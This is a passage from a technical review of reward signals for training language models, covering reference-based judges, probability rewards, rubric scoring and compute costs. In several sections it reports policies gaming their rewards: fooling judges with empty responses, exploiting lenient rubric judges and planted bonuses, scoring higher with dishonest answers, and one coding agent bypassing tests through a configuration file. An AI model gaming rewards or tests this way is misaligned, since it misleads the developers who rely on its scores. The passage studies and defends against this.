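| 72B judge, soft score | 30.3 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| 7B judge, yes or no | 27.3 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| 7B judge, soft score | 31.2 | 30.0 | 30.3 |

In the table, both judges beat the rules with every algorithm, and soft scores added 1.5 to 5.3 points. Soft scores did not help in every experiment, however. The 2025 version of the paper also tested REINFORCE++, and with that algorithm soft scores made no difference for the small judge and lowered the result by 1.5 points for the large one. On school mathematics, soft and yes-or-no rewards gave nearly the same results, probably because the judge rarely gives an intermediate score when comparing two mathematical answers.

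The best 7-billion-parameter policy scored 31.2%, compared with 22.6% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. However, the larger model had no training on these exams, and teaching the small model to imitate the reference answers was enough to bring it to 23.1%, slightly ahead of the larger one. The comparison with rules better measures what the judge contributes. Using the small judge's soft scores instead of rules added 3.7 to 7.7 points.

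Even that gain may be overstated, because Qwen2.5-72B also graded the test. If the policy learned to exploit the grader's mistakes in training, those mistakes could have raised its test score too. On other benchmarks, the policy trained with the small judge beat the one trained with rules by 1.0 points in mathematics and 2.3 in general knowledge. The general-knowledge questions are multiple choice, so a lenient grader is much less likely to inflate those scores.

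When Su and colleagues increased the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with rewards from the small judge but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with rule-based rewards. The 2025 version of the paper describes the rule as checking whether the reference answer appears in the response. A policy could pass this check by listing several candidate answers, though the experiments don't establish that this caused the decline.

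The small judge needed its special training. When Su and colleagues used an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge with REINFORCE, the policy ended at 10.9%, worse than before training. They suggest that the ordinary model assigned very low probabilities to correct answers, so its soft scores were uninformative even when its verdicts were right.

### How accurate the judges are

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of judge on 1,000 questions, each with a reference answer, one right response and one wrong one. At least two people labelled every response. A harder set, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 responses on which five strong language models split three to two.

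| Verifier | Numbers | Text answers | VerifyBench overall | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 85.6 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 57.6 | 61.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained verifier) | 94.2 | 89.4 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0 | 91.4 | 95.9 | 87.9 |

On text answers, the rules are barely better than chance. They score higher on the hard set only because 70.9% of its responses are wrong, so a program that rejected everything would get that score. Several large models score below that because they tend to accept wrong answers. Common errors include rejecting a list of values given in a different order and rejecting an equivalent formula that the policy had not simplified.

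Yan and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with several of these judges. Judges that did well on VerifyBench produced larger gains, and weak ones sometimes left the policy worse than before training.

Newer systems do better by combining code with a model. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) collected recurring errors that a verifier made on 5,000 examples and, where possible, wrote small programs to handle them. It kept a program only if rerunning all the examples with it added no errors. At test time, the programs handle the cases they cover and GPT-5.4 mini judges the rest. This combination averaged 93.1% over four benchmarks, including 92.4% on VerifyBench-Hard. The same model with the benchmarks' standard prompts averaged 91.0%, and exact string matching averaged 57.4%. The programs also reduced calls to the model by 32%.

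### Judges that accept empty responses

A judge that is highly accurate on ordinary answers can still reward a policy that stops giving answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, usually a phrase introducing a solution with no solution after it, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

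They then gave a range of judges ten such responses, including single punctuation marks, to questions from five datasets, along with the reference answers. The table shows each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench and the share of these empty responses it accepted.

| Judge | VerifyBench accuracy | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
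| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Su and colleagues' 7B judge | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Repaired 7B judge | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The accuracies lie within about three points of each other, while the acceptance rates range from almost zero to four in five. Qwen2.5-72B, which agreed closely with people in Su and colleagues' tests, accepts two-thirds of the empty responses. Benchmarks don't reveal this flaw because the responses in them are genuine attempts at an answer. The fine-tuned mathematics verifier that Huang and colleagues tested failed in much the same way.

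To fix this, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from Su and colleagues' judge-training data, had GPT-4o mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually restates the task. They labelled these sentences as incorrect answers, added them to the original 160,000 examples and fine-tuned a new judge. None of the test responses appeared in the added data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of phrases to reject. It lost little or no accuracy on ordinary answers, but the fix covers only this family of tricks.

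Other defences were less dependable. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority of five votes lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's from 13% to 40%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked very well in mathematics, cutting the larger model's rate on one dataset from 79% to 3%. On general reasoning questions, where the judge often needs the question to interpret the answer, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

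### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A developer can also use the reference answer without a judge. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, VeriFree. The policy reasons about the question, then a program replaces its final answer with the reference answer. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning.

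The justification takes one step. Let x be the question, z the reasoning and y* the reference answer. An exact-match verifier gives 1 if the policy's answer y equals y* and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all the answers the policy might write after z, the reward is

Σ_y P(y | x, z) × 1[y = y*] = P(y* | x, z)

because every other term in the sum is zero. Reasoning that leads to the right answer 60% of the time therefore earns exactly 0.6, where a verifier would return 1 or 0 depending on which answer the policy happened to sample. Removing this randomness makes the updates less noisy. The probability takes only one forward pass to compute.

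Training with VeriFree also makes the reference answer more likely, with a weight proportional to the reward. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this weighting with an example in which the reasoning concludes that there are seven apples, but the correct answer is six. Earlier methods would still train the policy to write "6" after that reasoning. VeriFree gives this training little weight because "6" has a low probability there.

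The derivation assumes that only one string is correct. Suppose the reference is 8/5. One line of reasoning leads the policy to write "8/5" with probability 0.5 and "1.6" with probability 0.1. Another leads to "8/5" with probability 0.05 and "1.6" with probability 0.9. The first gets ten times the reward because only "8/5" counts, even though it leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and the second does so 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues limited the problem by training only on answers shorter than seven tokens. When they added equivalent forms of the answers to a mathematics dataset, results improved slightly.

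Long answers are also harder to score, because the probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and one unexpected synonym can bring it close to zero. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji et al., 2025) uses the average instead. For token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.0063 and the average is 0.537. Raising the first probability to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only to 0.55. Using the product in place of the average cut RLPR's accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%. RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without reasoning, so the policy gets no reward for answers it could already guess.

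Averaging, however, can hide a low probability on the one word that determines the answer's meaning. In a ten-token reference answer, nine tokens might each have a probability of 0.95, while the other is "not". If the reasoning supports "not" and it also has a probability of 0.95, the average is 0.95. If the reasoning points to the opposite conclusion and "not" has a probability of 0.05, the average is still 0.86. The tokens after "not" keep their high probabilities because the model predicts each one from the correct earlier tokens.

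The evidence on whether these methods match a judge is mixed. Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with VeriFree, and it scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.9% when trained with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the two methods were level. Yu and colleagues reran VeriFree on a different Qwen model, and it averaged 49.4% over seven benchmarks, below the 52.0% of a published model trained with a small verifier. RLPR averaged 53.6%, and rule-based rewards on the same training data gave 52.6%. The verifiers in these comparisons are small, and neither paper trained a policy against a judge as accurate as the best on VerifyBench.

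### Verifiable or judged?

Su and colleagues call their method RLVR, and there are good reasons to count a reference-based reward as verifiable. The reference fixes what is correct before the policy writes anything, and the judge's taste in writing should play no part. People who compare answers with a reference mostly agree on which are correct. Removing the reference also lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on VerifyBench from 95.8% to 78.9%.

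One reason to call this reward judged is that a trained network decides whether the answers match, and a policy can find inputs on which the network decides wrongly. Another is that the match itself is sometimes a matter of judgement. *AutoVerifier* gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact calculation but may count as equal in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. The reference answer alone doesn't show which standard applies.

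The second set of reasons should matter more to a developer choosing safeguards. A correct reference makes the judge's task easier, but the empty-response results show that it doesn't make the judge hard to exploit, so the reward needs the same precautions as any other judge's score. The probability reward fits neither label because it is calculated without checking the answer the policy wrote.

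## Scoring against a rubric

Most requests have no single correct answer to compare a response with, but an expert can often write a rubric, which is a list of what a good response needs. For a reply to a worried parent, the judge checks whether the reply tells the parent to get help, whether it names the warning signs, and so on, instead of rating the reply as a whole. Each question is narrow enough to answer yes or no, and a program adds up the answers.

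### From criteria to a reward

In the most common version, the judge scores each criterion 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted average:

reward = Σ(weight × criterion score) / Σ(weights)

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls, or mistakes to avoid, 0.9. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby with a temperature of 38.5 °C. With those weights, a rubric and the scores of three responses might look like this:

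| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help urgently | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains how to keep the baby comfortable | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Response A says only that the baby needs a doctor now. Response B discusses warning signs and comfort but never tells the parent to take the baby to a doctor, yet both get a reward of 1.9/2.9. Response C covers everything but recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for children, and it gets the highest reward, 2.0/2.9. All twelve verdicts are right, and the bad ranking comes from adding them up.

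The aspirin criterion is a penalty, worded so that avoiding the mistake earns the points. Other developers give the mistake a negative weight and divide by the positive weights alone. Response C then earns (2.0 − 0.9)/2.0, or 0.55, and the other two earn 0.50. GRPO produces the same advantages either way, because the second set of rewards is a shifted and stretched copy of the first. Some versions raise negative rewards to zero, which can change the advantages because a response that recommends aspirin and does nothing else then scores the same as an empty one.

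A developer can also have the judge read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10, instead of adding up weighted scores for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, although a weighted sum makes it easier to see how each criterion affected the reward.

### Who writes the criteria

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) sorts methods by how closely the criteria depend on the prompt. Constitutional AI, an early method, applies one fixed set of principles to every prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* and many later methods use a separate rubric for each prompt. Others revise the criteria during training to keep up with the policy, but the criteria and the policy may then drift together.

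Gunjal and colleagues tried scoring responses against a fixed list of criteria, such as "response is concise", and it did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. A fixed list can't cover details of a particular prompt, such as the baby's age or the aspirin. To create the prompt-specific rubrics, they gave GPT-4o or o3-mini a reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt.

Experts can write the criteria instead, but their wording also needs testing. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) describes how experts working for the data company Surge AI wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt. To test a criterion, the expert who wrote it graded a response by hand and checked that the judge agreed, then edited the response so that the correct verdict changed and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration,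 and the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration, so the expert reworded the criterion. The experts also did not split criteria as finely as possible, because a confidently wrong answer can then earn credit for parts of it.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order for research reports by gathering evidence before writing the request. A model breaks a topic into sub-questions and finds documents that answer them. It then writes both the research request and the rubric from that material, so that the criteria match the request and are supported by the evidence. An agent with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 9,000 of these pairs of requests and rubrics, matched or beat an earlier rubric-trained agent of the same size while using roughly a thirteenth of the GPU time. Half of its reward came from the rubric and the rest from format, citations and searching.

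### Gains and baselines

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. They compared rubric-based rewards with a judge's overall score from 1 to 10, given without a rubric. The best rubric version achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o mini supplied the training rewards and also graded HealthBench, so its grading mistakes may account for some of the 31% gain. Such mistakes are much less likely to affect the GPQA-Diamond result because the answers are multiple-choice.

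A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. All the policies in the table were trained on the same set of about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and scored on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without reference answer | 32.0% |
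| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone adds 7.8 points to the judge's overall score, and a rubric alone adds 8.1. Turning an available reference answer into a rubric adds another 4.2 points. The model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians', but only when the model had the reference answer. This may explain why, in other work that Mehta and colleagues cite, human-written rubrics led model-written ones by about 27 points of accuracy with the same judge.

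Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 ComplexConstraints prompts, most of them business writing, scheduling and similar tasks with many interlocking requirements. The share of criteria the model met on held-out prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost level with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had not received this training. The trained model also improved on two benchmarks by other groups, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. The largest gains there were in remembering instructions over a long conversation, although every training prompt was a single message. These results come from one run, and the baseline is the model before training, so they show that expert rubrics can train a model well but not whether they work better than another reward.

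*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared two rubric generators under the same training recipe. One, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, repeatedly splits broad criteria into finer ones. The other, the paper's own pipeline, drafts five rubrics for a prompt and tests each criterion on responses from a strong model and a weak one. If all the weak responses meet a criterion but only three of five strong ones do, the pipeline drops the criterion because it probably rewards the wrong thing. The pipeline also writes deliberately flawed responses to find faults that the rubric would miss.

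Qwen3.5-9B was trained on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with the rival's, and the resulting policies were scored on 500 other prompts against the physicians' criteria. The Rubricon policy scored 4.5% higher than the rival's and 20.5% higher than the starting model, and it kept its lead when two other judges rescored the responses. By these figures, the rival's policy scored about 15% higher than the starting model, so most of the improvement came from training on a reasonable rubric of either kind.

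Neither generator closely reproduces expert opinion. Across four benchmarks, rankings of eight models' responses using Rubricon's rubrics had an average correlation of 0.43 with rankings using expert rubrics, where 1 is full agreement. The rival's rubrics averaged 0.39. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated criteria.

### Giving some criteria back to a program

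Many rubrics contain criteria that code could check, such as whether a response gives the right time or number. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) score these criteria separately from the rest when training a model on questions about images. Suppose a criterion asks for the time at which a chart peaks, and the right answer is 14:30. A language model extracts the time from the response, then a fixed program compares it with 14:30 and sets the score. For criteria that need interpretation, the language model acts as an ordinary judge and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

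The extractor doesn't get the target value, because it might copy 14:30 from the rubric when the response never gave a time. It doesn't get the image either, because it could work out the answer itself and credit the response with it. Yu and colleagues also forbid criteria that only appear checkable by code. If the extractor returned "true" for "the man on the left wears a red hat", a program could compare that with "true", but the language model would still have made the decision. In the data for training their judge, about 61% of criteria were assigned to code.

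The test used ordinary responses and responses built to fool the scorer. Accuracy on the ordinary ones was about 95% with or without the code. On adversarial responses, the scorer wrongly gave credit 18.0% of the time with code and 21.2% without. On responses that reasoned about the question but never gave a final answer, it did so 11.5% of the time with code and 15.1% without. Showing the extractor everything, including the target, raised the error rate to 22.4% on adversarial responses and 15.7% on those with no final answer. The code helps, but a policy that found the adversarial tricks would still get undeserved credit almost one time in five.

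Yu and colleagues also give a response zero reward if it fails any essential criterion, so meeting minor criteria can't make up for the failure. In the fever example, response B would get zero, and so would response C if the developer marked the aspirin criterion as essential.

The model averaged 73.5 on 15 visual benchmarks before training. Training on final answers alone raised the average to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on which of three datasets was used. The rubric method raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2. Both methods' results come from their best checkpoints on these same benchmarks, which inflates the scores.

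### What counts as verifiable

Papers differ on whether rubric scores assigned by a language model count as verifiable rewards. Mehta and colleagues call their training RLVR, although GPT-5 mini decides whether a response meets each criterion. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, also describe criteria as verifiable and have a language model score them. Gunjal and colleagues instead present rubrics as a way to go beyond verifiable domains, and treat RLVR as the special case of a rubric with a single criterion that can be checked against a known answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubric rewards as a complement to verifiable ones and as a substitute where none exist.

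The case for the broader use is much the same as for reference answers, since written criteria also set the standard in advance and leave less to the judge's discretion. But the score still depends heavily on which model is the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority vote of three leading models on medical criteria. GPT-5 agreed with the vote 92.6% of the time, GPT-4o mini 82.9%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B only 61.9%, because it marked many criteria as met that the three models had marked as unmet.

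Yu and colleagues follow the most useful convention, which labels each criterion, rather than the whole rubric, as verifiable or judged. A criterion is verifiable if code scores it from a value in the response, and judged if a model scores it. Calling the whole reward verifiable hides which judge a developer needs to test. Even a rubric with only verifiable criteria depends on someone's choice of weights.

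### Lenient judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and measured the share of these credits that three reference models all rejected. With GPT-4o mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept rising while the score from the reference models levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

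With GPT-OSS-120B, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score was still improving at the end. A better judge is therefore the first remedy, though some exploitation remains. The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, though GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion as the whole, for example two warning signs where the rubric asked for three. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response only implied, and in 29%, for something merely related. Clearer criteria might prevent some of these errors, particularly those involving compound criteria.

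The second remedy is to stop training in time, which is hard to do using only the lenient judge's scores. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without a judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were under the policy without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the judge's own reward gave no warning, but the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the reference models' score.

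In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in the reward to see how a policy finds them. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever a response contained one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. Training without a bonus raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

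The policy exploited features sooner when they already tended to accompany good answers. On an instruction-following task, it began exploiting a bonus for certain words after about 116 steps and a bonus for self-praise, which was rarer in good answers, after 478 steps. The researchers propose using an agent to read the training logs and flag the step at which exploitation begins.

### Higher scores for worse answers

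A rubric can rank responses wrongly even when the judge gets every verdict right, as in the fever example. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem in training. Even after training with the stronger judge, leading models that scored responses against the rubric preferred the trained policy, while leading models without the rubric preferred the policy from before training. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The researchers attribute this to rubrics that reward a response for what it includes but don't cover important faults.

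*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. Its experiments measured coverage and appropriateness in medical policies built on Qwen3-4B. Coverage is the score on HealthBench criteria written for each prompt, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. Training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy's reply was nearly 11,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

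The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy can therefore gain more reward by adding easy items than by getting the main decision right.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as the stages of a medical consultation. A response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. In the fever example, one group might contain urgent help and no aspirin, with a weight of 1.9, and a second group might contain warning signs and comfort, with a weight of 1.0. Response A would still earn 0.66, but B and C would fall to 0.34. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response does something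 harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

The table shows what happened when the researchers changed one part of the reward at a time.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
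| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Changing how the same criteria combine did help, which is good evidence against the weighted sum. But the best versions recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness, so missing criteria may well explain part of the rest. In medicine, ProRubric was no better than the much simpler method of having the judge read the whole rubric and give one score. Its advantage was clearer in science, where it recovered 7.5 points, compared with at most 3.2 for the simpler changes.

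Imitation did better than any of these rewards on the medical task. A policy trained to copy sample responses from the rubric dataset scored 66.3 on appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. Outside the medical task, its GPQA-Diamond score fell from 41.1 to 36.0. Even so, a developer with good sample answers should try imitation before designing a rubric reward.

The damage also depends on the subject. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points under the weighted sum, and two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy. In science, one of these judges preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, so a judge without a rubric is not a reliable standard either.

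Two other remedies can be used together. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at every training step, so that the rubric the policy optimises against keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.

### Questions that have no answer

A rubric can also reward dishonesty directly if its writer assumed that the question had an answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks in which the supplied evidence can't support the conclusion the user demands. In one, the user asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19 outcomes and forbids hedging. The evidence includes no trials of preventing infection and only very uncertain results for hospital patients, so the honest answer is that nobody can derive a probability from it.

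Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this task that gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. A second model, which could read the rubric, answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Qin and colleagues repeated this with eleven rubric-writing models on 150 of the tasks. They counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. The share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4 mini. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, it ranged from 36% to 98%.

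These rates depend on which model decides that an answer is dishonest. On one fixed set of 45 rubrics and answers, the exploitation rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, which the main experiment used, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers also did not train a policy on the rubrics. The attacking model could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training would have to find the dishonest answer by sampling. It seems likely enough that it would, since models often give a confident answer when a user demands one.

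Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the number of exploited rubrics on the 45 difficult tasks from 16 to 10 for Claude Opus 5, from 19 to 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 30 to 22 for Claude Sonnet 5. When the rubrics were based on an explicit list of the claims that the evidence permits and forbids, the attacker exploited none of the 45. But somebody has to work out that list for each question, and a developer generating rubrics for thousands of prompts may not know which of them have no answer.

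## Cost, and experiments that swap one signal for another

The main reason to use a scalar reward model is that it takes little compute, so the last part of the rule of thumb depends on how much compute it saves. The saving varies with the size of the models, the length of the critiques and how long the rest of training waits for a score.

### Operations per score

For each token it reads or writes, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computing cost of a score is therefore roughly

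operations = 2 × parameters × tokens read and written

The table applies this to a 2,000-token response and critiques of 1,000 tokens, ignoring the prompt and the extra work that long texts cause.

| Scorer | Tokens | Operations | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar model | 2,000 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| 8B judge, one critique | 3,000 | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 1.5 |
| 32B judge, one critique | 3,000 | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 6 |
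| 32B judge, eight votes | 10,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 20 |

The model processes the response only once for all eight votes, because it can store its internal state and start each critique from there. If it processed the response afresh for each vote, the relative compute would be 48.

Most of the difference in compute between the 8B scalar model and the 32B judge comes from size. The judge has four times as many parameters, while writing the critique multiplies the number of operations by only 1.5. A judge of about 5.3 billion parameters would therefore use as many operations as the scalar model. A mixture-of-experts judge can use fewer, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion at a time, so one critique from it takes a little over half the operations of one score from the scalar model.

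For comparison, an 8B policy uses 3.2 × 10¹³ operations to write the response and about three times that to train on it. The scalar model therefore adds 25% to the policy's own operations, and the 32B judge adds 150%. In a run of 500 steps with 256 rollouts per step, on GPUs that each sustain 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, scoring would take about 4 GPU-hours with the scalar model, 21 with the 32B judge and 71 with eight votes.

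### Why critiques cause delay

An 8B judge performs only 1.5 times as many operations as the scalar model, but it can take far longer to return a score. The scalar model only has to read the response, which it can do in a single pass by handling all the tokens in parallel. The judge also has to write a critique one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, so a 1,000-token critique takes about 1,000 passes in a row. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this sequential writing as the main source of delay in online training.

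*History Rhymes* (2025) explains that the speed of each generation pass depends mostly on how fast the GPU can fetch the model's weights from memory. A server can generate many critiques at once and share each fetch among them, but no single critique finishes sooner. A training step also has to wait for its longest response. In one step that *History Rhymes* measured, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. If scoring starts only after generation ends, the step must then wait for the longest critique too.

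Developers can reduce this delay by scoring each response as soon as it is complete, while the policy is still generating others. *RollPacker* (2025) also runs the judge on the same GPUs as the policy, and sharing them more efficiently made training steps up to 1.25 times faster. Scoring responses during generation saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of computation, so a developer who pays for the judge by the token still pays the same amount.

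### Measured shares of training time

Rule-based checks can take almost no time. In the first reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), computing the rewards for 150 steps took about 11 seconds (0.003 hours). For the 8B model, generating the responses took 0.99 hours, 37% of the total.

Rubric judging can take more than half of each training step. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) reports 60 seconds per step for judging, 40 for generating responses and 15 for updating the policy. Switching to Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge cut judging to 18 seconds, about a quarter of the shorter step, and only slightly lowered the HealthBench score. The switch is risky, though, because Mahmoud and colleagues found the same model far too lenient on medical criteria.

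Revising rubrics during training adds still more time. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), 500 steps took 25 hours with fixed rubrics and an estimated 51 and 60 hours with two methods that rewrote them. The paper's own method, the faster of the two, passed the fixed rubrics' final score in half as many steps and 22.5 hours, so slower steps don't necessarily mean longer training for the same result. Comparing responses with each other also adds time. When Wang and colleagues counted each rollout's wins against the rest of its group, training took 13.2 hours instead of 10.5.

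The choice of scorer affects training time less when responses are very long. *History Rhymes* found that generation took 91% of training time for a mathematics model and 84% for a code model when responses could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 or more. Writing a 1,000-token critique of a 30,000-token response adds only about 3% to the computation the judge needs to read the response.

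### Costs that the formula omits

Checking code requires sandboxes, which use ordinary processors and memory instead of GPUs. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Amazon runs for this purpose. In two weeks, the system created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs of coding agents, with up to 11,858 running at once. At the usual size of two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory each, that peak reserves nearly 24,000 virtual processors. Most of this capacity sits idle, because the sandboxes that agents worked in spent 74% to 91% of their time waiting for the model's next action.

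The reward accounts for only part of that cost, since a coding agent needs a sandbox regardless of which signal scores it. Amazon then runs the tests in a separate sandbox. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that such verification takes little time on average but is occasionally very slow, which can hold up a whole group of rollouts.

A rule-based verifier is not always the fastest reward signal to compute, and in some tasks running it is the slowest part of training. If an agent's job is to build a machine-learning model, the verifier has to train and test that model to score it. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) calls ordinary reinforcement learning prohibitively slow under these conditions, and replaces the real tasks with synthetic ones that run quickly.

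Verifiers also need maintenance. Yan and colleagues took 500 reference solutions to software problems and ran the tests under different conditions. The verdict changed for 15 of them, including 11 when the researchers blocked internet access. Amazon's system now checks before training that each task's reference solution passes and that an empty solution fails, and it has rejected two tasks as a result. The computing for this check is cheap, at 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, but the engineers' time probably isn't. The engineers also had to stop an agent from bypassing the tests with a configuration file, and to close a security hole that let unrelated programs run commands inside the sandboxes.

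For a scalar reward model, the largest omitted cost is usually human labels. Baldo and colleagues trained their counselling reward model on about 30,000 comparisons. The 500-step run above needs 128,000 scores, so that would be about one human comparison for every four scores. Reusing the reward model in later runs spreads the cost, but a policy that has changed a lot may need fresh labels.

### Judge quality without the critique

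Once a model has processed a response, its internal activations may already contain a good deal of information about it, so several groups try to extract a score at that point. *PAIR* (2026) applies two small linear functions to a model's stored activations to score each step an agent takes. It estimates that the 770,000 scores in a typical 500-step run would take 2.5 minutes, compared with 107 GPU-hours for a language-model judge. The functions must be trained first.

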